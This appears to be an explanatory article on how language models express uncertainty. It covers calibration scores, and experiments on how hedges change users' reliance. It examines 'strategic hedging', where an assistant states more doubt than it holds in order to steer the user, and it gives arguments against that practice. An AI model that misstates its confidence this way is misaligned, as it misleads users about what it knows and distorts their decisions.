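# Expressed uncertainty in language-model answers and strategic hedging

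## How language models express uncertainty, and what calibration requires

Expressed uncertainty is whatever a language model's answer conveys, in words or numbers, about how likely the answer is to be wrong. An answer may include a percentage, a word such as "probably", or an opening such as "I'm not sure, but...", or it may give no such signal. People rely less on answers that express doubt, so a developer can either have an assistant report the confidence it has or have it express more doubt to keep users from deferring too much. The second approach is strategic hedging, which means choosing how much doubt to express for its effect on the user rather than for its accuracy.

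Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks an assistant for its opinion. The assistant estimates from the details supplied that the user has a 90% chance of losing the money. It could say, "I expect you to lose this money, and I'd put the chance at about 90%." It could say, "I'm not sure, but it might be risky." Or it could set out the facts (the rent, the terms of the deal, how many months of losses the savings would cover) without giving a verdict.

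The 90% answer expresses uncertainty numerically. The words "I'm not sure" and "might" express it verbally, and both are hedges, phrases that weaken a claim. A first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...", presents the doubt as the system's own, while a general hedge, such as "It's not clear, but...", mentions no speaker. Linguists call hedges weakeners, phrases such as "I'm certain that..." strengtheners, and both epistemic markers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) counts abstention ("I don't know") as another way to express uncertainty, alongside marker words and numeric scores. The word "risky" also weakens the hedged answer. Almost any new restaurant might be risky, so the answer replaces a forecast of loss with a much safer claim.

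Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, for instance by not investing in a restaurant that would have made money. Underreliance means rejecting it when it is right, for instance by investing anyway and losing the savings. If the assistant's 90% estimate is accurate, nine in ten such warnings are correct, so a hedge that leads some users to ignore warnings at random will cause about nine cases of underreliance for each case of overreliance it prevents.

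### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

Internal confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer being right, as far as anyone can measure it. Expressed confidence is the level that the answer's wording or stated number conveys. Perceived confidence is how sure the reader thinks the model is. In the restaurant case, internal confidence is 90%, the hedged answer might express something near 50%, and perceived confidence depends on how the user interprets "might".

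Every measure of internal confidence is indirect. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can use the probabilities the model gives to the option letters. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) rescaled the probabilities of A, B, C and D to sum to one and took the largest. When there are no options, researchers can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count agreement. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) scored each sentence by the share of fresh responses that did not contradict it. If nine of ten fresh answers to the restaurant question forecast a loss, the forecast scores 0.9. Other methods use hidden states, the numbers a model computes between its input and output.

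Resampling measures how stable a model's answer is, so a model that repeats the same mistake ten times scores a perfect 1.0. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) accept this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They say "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, whether or not the answer is true.

Expressed confidence is easy to measure when it is a percentage, but confidence expressed in words has to be rated on a scale. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin et al., 2026) used a second language model to rate the decisiveness of a text from 0 to 1, and on short texts its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) relied on human raters, who sorted answers into hedged, qualified and assertive.

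To measure perceived confidence, researchers have to ask readers. Terranova and colleagues asked for lower and upper bounds on the probability the model seemed to assign to its answer being correct, and English readers' bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average. Readers also differ, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents perceived confidence as a distribution across readers, with an average and a degree of agreement.

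### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Formally, a system is calibrated when, for every level of confidence c that it states,

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c.

Of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are true, and likewise at every other level.

Take a system that answers ten questions, stating 80% on five of them and 40% on the other five. It gets four right in the 80% group and two right in the 40% group. Accuracy equals stated confidence in both groups, so on these ten answers the system is calibrated. (Ten answers prove nothing about a real system. They only keep the arithmetic short.)

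A system that gets the same six answers right but states 60% confidence every time also satisfies the equation, since six in ten of its 60% claims are true. But the constant figure doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues use the same 60% figure to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Hedges can have the same problem, since an assistant that opens every answer with "I'm not sure, but..." may match its average error rate without showing which answers are more likely to be wrong.

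Researchers use several scores to measure these failures. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The table applies these scores to the two systems above and to a third that understates its confidence, reporting 60% whenever 80% would be accurate.

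| System | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graded | 80% on five answers (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 60% on all ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Understating | 60% on five answers (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Understating breaks calibration but leaves the ranking intact, because the confident answers move down without passing the doubtful ones.

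The Brier score also penalizes misreporting. If the assistant's probability for a claim is q and it states p, its expected score, calculated using q, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so truthful reporting gives the best expected score. A score with this property is called a "proper scoring rule", and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose the Brier score for *ConfidenceBench* because of it. In the restaurant case, where the assistant is 90% confident, its expected score is 0.09 if it states 90% and 0.18 if it states 60%.

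Calibration is defined over groups of claims, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. A 90% forecast that turns out wrong may still have come from a perfectly calibrated system. We can still ask whether a single answer's wording matches the model's internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call this match faithful calibration, and reserve factual calibration for the match with accuracy. A model can have one without the other. Suppose it has 90% internal confidence in claims that are true only 60% of the time. It is faithful if it states 90% and factually calibrated if it states 60%.

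### The inflated hedge and what resembles it

An inflated hedge expresses more doubt than the assistant has. For example, "I'm not sure, but it might be risky" is an inflated hedge if the assistant is 90% confident of a loss, but an honest one if it is 55% confident. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell which kind of hedge it is.

An assistant that lowers its stated confidence to correct for a bad record is trying to be accurate, whereas one that hedges strategically lowers it because of how the user might react. Suppose an assistant's 90% forecasts have come true six times in ten, and it states 60% for that reason. Given that record, 60% is its best estimate.

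Models can also hedge too much out of habit, because training rewarded cautious phrasing in general, and not because anyone chose the hedge with this user's decision in mind. The closest evidence comes from Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026). *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models on sets of simulated forecasts about floods, cancer and four other subjects. For each set, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and 0.37 for uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting phrases in the right order. All nine models mostly used a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whether the simulated forecasts were close together or far apart. Giving the models the summary statistics did not help, which suggests that the problem is word choice rather than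 arithmetic.

This is limited evidence about habit for two reasons. The score penalises models for leaving phrases unused, and GPT-5.4's score rises from 0.37 to 0.57 with a different measure of spread. The models were also describing someone else's forecast, so the experiment shows a preference for middling words but does not measure doubt about their own answers.

A model that hedges out of habit should do so at about the same rate whoever is asking, while one that hedges strategically should do so more when a user seems about to act on the answer, even if its internal confidence is unchanged. Sadi and colleagues made a similar comparison, though they studied safety caveats rather than expressions of doubt. They put fifty harmless safety questions to five models under different descriptions of the user. Claiming to be a physician or a researcher did not reduce the caveats, which looks like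 habit. A test for strategic hedging would need the same design plus an estimate of internal confidence.

The facts-only answer expresses no confidence in a loss, so the calibration equation applies only to any confidence stated in the facts themselves. Calibration doesn't determine which questions an assistant must answer. Leaving out a verdict also differs from abstaining. If an assistant is 90% confident of a loss, saying "I don't know whether you would lose the money" misrepresents what it knows. Leaving the judgment to the user does not mislead in that way, because it makes no claim about the assistant's knowledge.

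### How closely models' words follow their internal confidence

A model might use "perhaps" in an unusual way but still use it consistently, so a reader could learn what the model means by it. Liu and Cohan tested for this weaker kind of reliability in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one marker, such as "perhaps", per sentence when uncertain. For each marker, they then calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it.

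These averages predicted internal confidence fairly well within a dataset, but less well across datasets. For GPT-5, they differed from the internal confidence of new sentences by 0.11 on average within the same dataset and by 0.26 on a different one. A hedge that goes with one level of confidence on trivia may therefore go with quite a different level on science questions. The averages were also close together, with a typical spread of only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, so different hedges often accompanied similar internal confidence.

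The ranking of markers by internal confidence was much less consistent across datasets when Liu and Cohan stopped counting "no hedge" as a marker. The correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the dependable information is therefore in whether the model hedges at all, and the choice between "probably" and "I'm not sure" adds little.

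That coarse signal is even weaker when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models with no instruction to express doubt. The models did not hedge in 75% of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. The researchers also asked each question with a key detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers the shortened question has to guess whom it is about. Yet the models hedged about as often in wrong answers to the shortened questions as in wrong answers to the full ones (27% against 22%, a difference within the range of chance). The prompt asked for concise answers and the models ran with little or no reasoning, both of which may have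 reduced hedging. The researchers could compare hedging only with correctness, because the service they used returned no token probabilities from which to estimate internal confidence.

Gani and colleagues did compare decisiveness with internal confidence, for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They scored each reasoning step as 1 minus the gap between its decisiveness and the model's internal confidence, which they estimated in three ways: from token probabilities, from hidden states combined with token probabilities, and from resampling. The estimates varied considerably with the method. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the average confidence on a set of very hard expert questions was 0.61, 0.82 and 0.70, respectively. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.55, and its accuracy was 0.11.

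So the wording was underconfident by the faithful standard, because it expressed more doubt than any of the three estimates of the model's internal confidence implied. It was also badly overconfident by the factual standard, because it expressed far less doubt than the model's record warranted. The size of the gap between wording and internal confidence also depends on the measure. In the same text, an auditor looking for inflated hedges would find a gap of 0.06 with token probabilities and 0.28 with hidden states. These figures describe intermediate reasoning, not final answers, but anyone who accuses an assistant of inflating its hedges will also have to choose a measure.

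A model's confidence also becomes less accurate when the model puts it into words. Terranova and colleagues compared four signals of confidence in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by resampling and then hedges. Stated percentages were the worst, although they look more exact than a hedge like "probably". Token probabilities lost their advantage in a smaller check on free-form answers, where both they and hedges were very poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.54 and 0.49 respectively.

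### The usual error is too much confidence

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then attempt them. An audit left 87 valid problems. The model's average stated probability of success on these was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% for every problem. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. Part of the gap between stated and actual success comes from the design, because selecting problems with high estimates also tends to select overestimates.

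Models show the same tendency on factual questions. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions rooted in particular languages and cultures, finds that most models are right only 20% to 50% of the time when they report more than 90% confidence.

There are clear exceptions. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and had one of the two best Brier scores, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a similar split on an easy chart-reading quiz. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% confidence on average and was right 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also stated 98% but was right 97% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and was right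 97% of the time.

Difficulty explains some of this, since a model that expresses 90% confidence in every answer will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But the models in the chart quiz faced identical questions, and some were still overconfident while others were underconfident. A developer therefore cannot justify an extra hedge in the restaurant answer on the grounds that language models tend to be overconfident, because for some models and questions the hedge would make existing underconfidence worse.

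The main evidence on why training favours confidence concerns models from 2023. Developers commonly refine a model by asking people to choose between pairs of answers, training a reward model to predict those choices, and then training the language model to score well with the reward model. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested one open reward model on differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. The human choices used to train the reward model showed only a slight bias, with expressions of doubt appearing in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. But the GPT and LLaMA-2 models that the researchers compared went from using more expressions of doubt than of certainty before preference training to the reverse afterwards.

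Tests have the same effect. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that guessing is the best policy on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The benchmark also gives no credit for an accurate hedge.

These results depend on what developers reward. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of hedges and percentages but worsened the calibration of token probabilities and resampling. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for confidence scores that matched their agreement under resampling, with extra weight on answers where the model had judged its own match accurately. They report gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. A separate step then turns each score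 into a suitable hedge, and developers can adjust that step to a user's preferences without retraining the model. The same step would make it easy to inflate hedges, because a developer would only have to pair each score with a more doubtful phrase.

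## What experiments show about hedged answers and user reliance

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured how a hedge affects what people do with an answer. In September 2023, they had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions online, most of them with help from a fictional search assistant called "AI system A". The researchers adapted the questions from a medical dataset so that few lay people would know the answers and search engines would not show them immediately. The assistant's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could consult any source, including the links in each answer and the rest of the web.

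A control group of 104 people saw plain answers that opened with "Yes" or "No". For 92 others, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another 94, half opened with a general hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right. The remaining 114 people worked without the assistant and did not know it existed.

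| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the system's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Accuracy on all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy where the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy where the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
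| Searched the internet themselves | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the system by 6.1 percentage points and raised their accuracy by 8.9, both statistically significant effects. Nearly all of the gain came from questions the system got wrong, where accuracy rose from 33.0% to 47.8%. That breakdown was exploratory, unlike the main comparisons, which Kim and colleagues had registered in advance. People without the AI still did slightly better than any group that had it, and they took less time, at 1.57 minutes per question against 2.13 for the control group. They reached the system's answer on their own 58.4% of the time.

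The hedges seem to have worked by leading people to consult other sources. When an answer carried a first-person hedge, the share of people who said they had based their own answer on the system's fell from 73% to 57%, and the share who searched the internet rose from 23% to 34%. Searching helped because the internet was a better source than the assistant. Even on the questions the assistant got wrong, people without the assistant were right 65% of the time. A user without a better source would gain less from the same hedge.

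### First-person and general hedges

General hedges had smaller effects, and none of the differences between that group and the control group was significant. Within the group, however, people agreed significantly less often with hedged answers. They saw general hedges on half of the answers and agreed with 70.9% of those, compared with 84.7% of the unhedged ones. The matching drop for first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, but only first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system.

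One explanation is that first-person hedges also made people more careful with unhedged answers. Participants who saw these hedges had an accuracy of 73.6% on unhedged answers and 75.7% on hedged ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are about ten percentage points above the control group's 63.9%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using a system that sometimes expressed uncertainty, and little from the hedge on any particular answer. If so, adding a hedge to one answer may also change how the user treats the next.

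Kim and colleagues asked participants who had seen hedges to explain when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of these 186 people, 102 said it had trouble answering the particular question, for instance because its sources conflicted. Ten said the question was hard, and three guessed that the software added a hedge whenever a certainty score fell too low. Only five thought the hedge was there to make them check the answer. A few others suspected that the hedges were meant to make the system look thoughtful, protect its credibility, avoid liability or follow a rule about medical advice.

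These explanations depended somewhat on the wording. People who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limits more often than people who saw general hedges (21% against 7%), and blamed conflicting information or a hard question less often (41% against 52%). But under either wording, most people took the hedge as information about the answer. They were mistaken, because the hedges were placed at random, and users would make the same mistake about an inflated hedge.

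### When a hedge costs more than it saves

The control group's assistant answered with a flat "Yes" or "No" and was wrong half the time, so "I'm not sure" was a fair description of every answer. The hedges corrected this overconfidence without overstating doubt, so the improvement in accuracy is not evidence that overstating doubt would help. In the restaurant example, the assistant is 90% confident of a loss, and if that confidence is accurate, there is no overconfidence to correct.

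The figures do allow a rough estimate of what a hedge would do to the users of a more accurate system. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% where the system was wrong, a gain of 8.4 points. Where the system was right, it lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.7 points. If the system is right with probability p, the hedge changes the user's accuracy, in percentage points, by

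8.4(1 − p) − 3.7p.

The hedge has no net effect when the system is right about 69% of the time (p = 8.4/12.1). It helps if the system is right less often than that and does harm if it is right more often. For general hedges, the corresponding gain is 15.2 points and the loss is 11.7, so the break-even point is about 57%.

| How often the system is right | Effect of a first-person hedge | Effect of a general hedge |
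| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | +2.4 points | +1.8 points |
| 70% | −0.1 points | −3.6 points |
| 90% | −2.5 points | −9.0 points |

These numbers are only an illustration. They come from an exploratory comparison in a single experiment, and the effects may not carry over to a system with a different record. They also depend on which value I use for accuracy on unhedged right answers, because Kim and colleagues give both 92.9% and 92.2%. With the lower value, the break-even point for first-person hedges moves to 74% and the loss at 90% shrinks to 1.9 points. The comparison between groups shows no loss, since people who saw first-person hedges did slightly better than the control group even where the system was right. I use the within-group figures because they isolate the effect of hedging one answer rather than another, which is the choice an assistant faces.

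 Neither comparison says how people would treat a hedge from a system they knew to be right nine times in ten.

Compared with people who had no AI, the control group scored 10.6 points higher where the system was right and 31.7 points lower where it was wrong. By the same calculation, access to the system would start to help once it was right about 75% of the time. On these figures, if a system is accurate enough to be worth consulting, putting a first-person hedge on every answer would not help users overall.

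So far the calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If following a wrong answer did four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a first-person hedge would prevent about as much harm as it caused at 90% accuracy. That could justify hedging a confident "go ahead", but not the restaurant warning, because rejecting a correct warning does more harm than following a wrong one.

### What an unhedged answer conveys

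People seem to treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the openings, such as "I think it's...", of an agent's 106 answers to hard questions about capital cities. Participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up later, without seeing the city itself. They relied on expressions of certainty nearly 90% of the time and on plain statements about equally often, but after a hedge they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

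That is a swing of about 80 points, compared with 6 to 14 in the medical experiment, probably because people had only Marvin's wording to judge by, whereas the medical answers came with an explanation and links. The trivia result is better evidence of how people interpret the wording than of how much a hedge would influence someone who had read a full answer. It also suggests that "You will lose this money" would sound about as sure as "I'm certain you will lose this money", so an assistant cannot avoid conveying confidence just by leaving the markers out.

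In a second set of experiments, people saw Marvin's complete answers, played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Each version had 25 new players. When Marvin sounded certain only on right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, players chose correctly 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds, and players chose correctly in only 66% of the miscalibrated rounds. That rate recovered to 98% once the hedges were accurate again. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out careless ones, which may make the players look better at reading hedges than most people are.

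The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 50 participants each, in which each person played with several agents. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's...", when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually hedged. They relied about 10% more on answers to questions involving calculation. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7% on average, although it had no bearing on whether the answer was right. A developer therefore can't assume that a given hedge will reduce reliance by a fixed amount, because the effect depends on the subject and on how the assistant normally talks.

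User reliance also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. As in the Marvin experiment, they saw only how the answer began. They relied on expressions of certainty 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Reliance on hedged answers was about the same in French and German as in English, but higher in Japanese.

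Hedges are more common in Japanese, which may be why readers discount them. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models tested, followed the same norm. When Rathi and colleagues prompted it to express its confidence, 59% of the markers it used in Japanese were weak. They estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain by how often people relied on it when it did. The estimated risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. So a developer who tested a hedge on English speakers and then translated it could badly misjudge its effect on Japanese speakers.

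### Where the hedges fall

In the medical experiment, hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much better hedges work when they appear on errors. The researchers used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI system, which sees the available pieces, selects one and places it. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. The researchers recruited 210 people in the United Kingdom, split them into five groups, and asked them to judge each move from the describer's position. Four of the groups could not see the board.

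| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Message, description and hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the model's own estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

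With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped a good deal, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves helped further, and people then performed nearly as well as those who could see the board. But nobody could deploy that policy, because the researchers used the answer key to place the hedges.

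To test a rule that a real system could use, they asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge whenever its probabilities were widely spread. This rule hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, a precision of 69%, which is barely better than chance because 64% of the moves were wrong. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by only 6.9. By the same calculation as before, the hedges would help only if the system were right less than about 27% of the time. They showed no sign of helping people tell right moves from wrong ones, and the measured loss in that ability was not statistically significant.

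Hedging did the most damage when the move was right, where acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Only 13 right moves were hedged, and Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for this figure. The result still matters for strategic hedging, because an assistant that hedges when it has good reason to be confident will mostly be hedging right answers.

Hedging some answers could plausibly make the others look safer than they are, but these experiments do not establish that it does. When the hedges followed the model's own estimate, acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, although the researchers did not show that this rise was more than chance. When hedges fell only on errors, acceptance of the errors left unhedged dropped from 51% to 37%. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges did better than the control group on wrong answers that had no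 hedge (43.6% against 33.0%), while people who saw general hedges did about as well as the control group (32.8%).

Warning about every answer would avoid that risk, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) observes that users often accept wrong answers despite the general warnings that the major platforms already display.

Randomly placed hedges helped in the medical experiment, while hedges based on a weak estimate did not help in the puzzle experiment, most likely because people answering medical questions could search for a better answer. The puzzle judges could say they would undo a move or ask for an explanation, but the recording did not change in response, and they had no independent way to find out which piece the AI had placed. Poelitz and colleagues write that hedges in the medical study reduced acceptance "without improving accuracy". That fits the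 comparison between hedged and unhedged answers within a group, but it is wrong for the comparison between groups, where first-person hedges improved accuracy by 8.9 points.

### Whether hedges make people check

Hedges could help users by prompting them to check answers, and people did check hedged answers more often in a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (2025). Six people answered trivia questions with help from a chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers were right, and each came with a citation that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure..." and 30% of those that did not. After opening a source, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

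Six people are too few to establish the size of any of these effects. Sohn and colleagues also break down adoption by whether the citation matched, not by whether the answer was right, so their results don't show that the extra checking led to better answers. The larger medical experiment only partly supports the pilot. First-person hedges led more people to say they had searched the internet but did not increase clicks on the linked sources. The click rate was 9.9% for hedged answers and 14.3% for unhedged ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

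People may also ask an assistant more questions when it expresses uncertainty. *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* ("The dual effects of expressed uncertainty in human-computer interaction", 2025) reports an experiment in which 547 people chatted with a language model about a disputed scientific topic. Highly uncertain statements lowered trust in the information and its source, and made the risks of the technology or topic seem larger and the benefits smaller. But people who saw these statements also had longer conversations with more turns. This suggests curiosity, but asking the same assistant more questions does not check its answer against another source.

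A hedge meant to protect a user's judgment may also make the user slightly less confident in it. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges reduced people's confidence in their final answers from 4.42 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' confidence in their own decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when a system gave advice with high certainty and 5.6 when its certainty was low.

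### How hedges change beliefs

Most of these experiments record whether people accept an answer, so they miss changes in conviction that don't change the decision. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured conviction by asking 304 people in the United States to rate claims from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. Half of the claims were factual, and half were opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each response had hedged, plain and emphatic versions with the same content and level of detail.

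On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Hedging removed about a third of the effect of a plain response. Plain responses were also more likely than hedged ones to make people switch sides, but emphatic responses were not. People moved away from the AI's position in 23% of cases after a hedged response and in about 18% after a plain or emphatic one, so hedging sometimes pushed people the other way.

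In the factual task, the AI was always right, so participants who moved less because of a hedge ended up further from the truth. The opinion task had no correct answers, and the AI argued for the participant's view as often as against it. Participants moved less overall in the opinion task than in the factual one (10.9 points against 15.4), but the experiment could not show whether moving less left them better off.

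Wu and colleagues call the plain version "medium confidence". *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, published by Xu, Song and Lee in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 2025, uses a similar label in an experiment with the word-guessing game Codenames. The researchers divided 156 people into groups whose AI helper expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether the helper was accurate or not.

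Xu and colleagues describe their medium level as "expressed in plain text", which suggests ordinary statements with no added marker, as in the belief experiment. If so, this does not support mild hedging, and both results favour plain wording over hedges and over emphatic certainty. Matching words to confidence remains a problem, because plain wording was the most persuasive in the belief experiment and drew about as much reliance as "I'm certain" in the trivia experiment. The wording that users like best may therefore also lead them to rely too much on a weak system.

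### Advice about a user's own decision

These experiments used medical facts, capital cities, puzzle pieces and word games, and none gave people advice about a decision whose consequences they would have to live with. The opinion task comes closest, but its participants judged strangers' opinions as imaginary members of a discussion board. Kim and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they ask about their own symptoms.

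Hedging may have different effects when someone asks whether to invest in a friend's restaurant. That person may know things the assistant does not, such as how the friend handled an earlier business. Ignoring the assistant's forecast might then be wiser than rejecting a trivia answer, and hedges would do less harm than the break-even calculation implies. But the user cannot look up whether the restaurant will fail. A hedge can prompt them to consult an accountant, but it cannot lead them to the kind of ready answer that helped people in the medical experiment.

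The user may also want a particular answer. Someone who has already promised the money to a friend could take "I'm not sure, but it might be risky" as permission to go ahead, or the wording might hardly affect them. In the belief experiment, people with strong initial views changed them less, and whether a response was hedged, plain or emphatic made much less difference to them than to people with weak views. However, those views were about other people's claims, and no participant's savings depended on them.

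In a direct test, researchers would recruit people who were about to make a real choice and measure the assistant's internal confidence in its forecast. They would randomly assign each person an answer that expressed the assistant's doubt accurately or exaggerated it, then record what people decided and how it turned out. Exaggerating doubt about a choice that could cost participants money would be hard to justify, so researchers might have to start with low-stakes or reversible decisions.

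## The view that stated confidence must match actual confidence

Exaggerating doubt is hard to justify in an experiment, and on one view it is no easier to justify in ordinary conversation. On this view, any confidence an assistant expresses must match its actual confidence. If it is 90% confident that the user will lose money on the restaurant, it should not express 60% confidence, even to stop the user from deferring to it. It may still correct its estimate if its past forecasts have been inaccurate, or decline to give a forecast.

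Supporters of this view can appeal to accuracy, honesty or respect for the user. The choice matters because each rules out something different.

### The accuracy argument

The Brier score penalises an assistant for stating a probability it does not hold. Suppose the assistant gives a loss probability q and states p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the user would lose the money and p² if not. Weighting these by the assistant's own probabilities gives the expected score stated earlier:

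q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A model that is 90% confident but states 60% doubles its expected penalty. Misreporting adds the square of the gap between stated and actual confidence, so small misreports add very little. Stating 85% raises the expected penalty only from 0.09 to 0.0925. The argument is therefore strong against saying "I'm not sure" when confidence is high, but very weak against understating confidence by a few points.

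One objection is that the Brier score measures the report, not the user's decision. Suppose the user would lose $50,000 if the restaurant failed and gain $150,000 if it succeeded. Investing is profitable on average if the chance of failure is below 75%. A user who hears 60% will therefore invest, and will lose $30,000 on average if the assistant's actual estimate of 90% is right. But if success would bring only $25,000, the user should invest only if the chance of failure is below a third. Both 60% and 90% are above that threshold, so the misreport does no harm, even though it doubles the Brier penalty.

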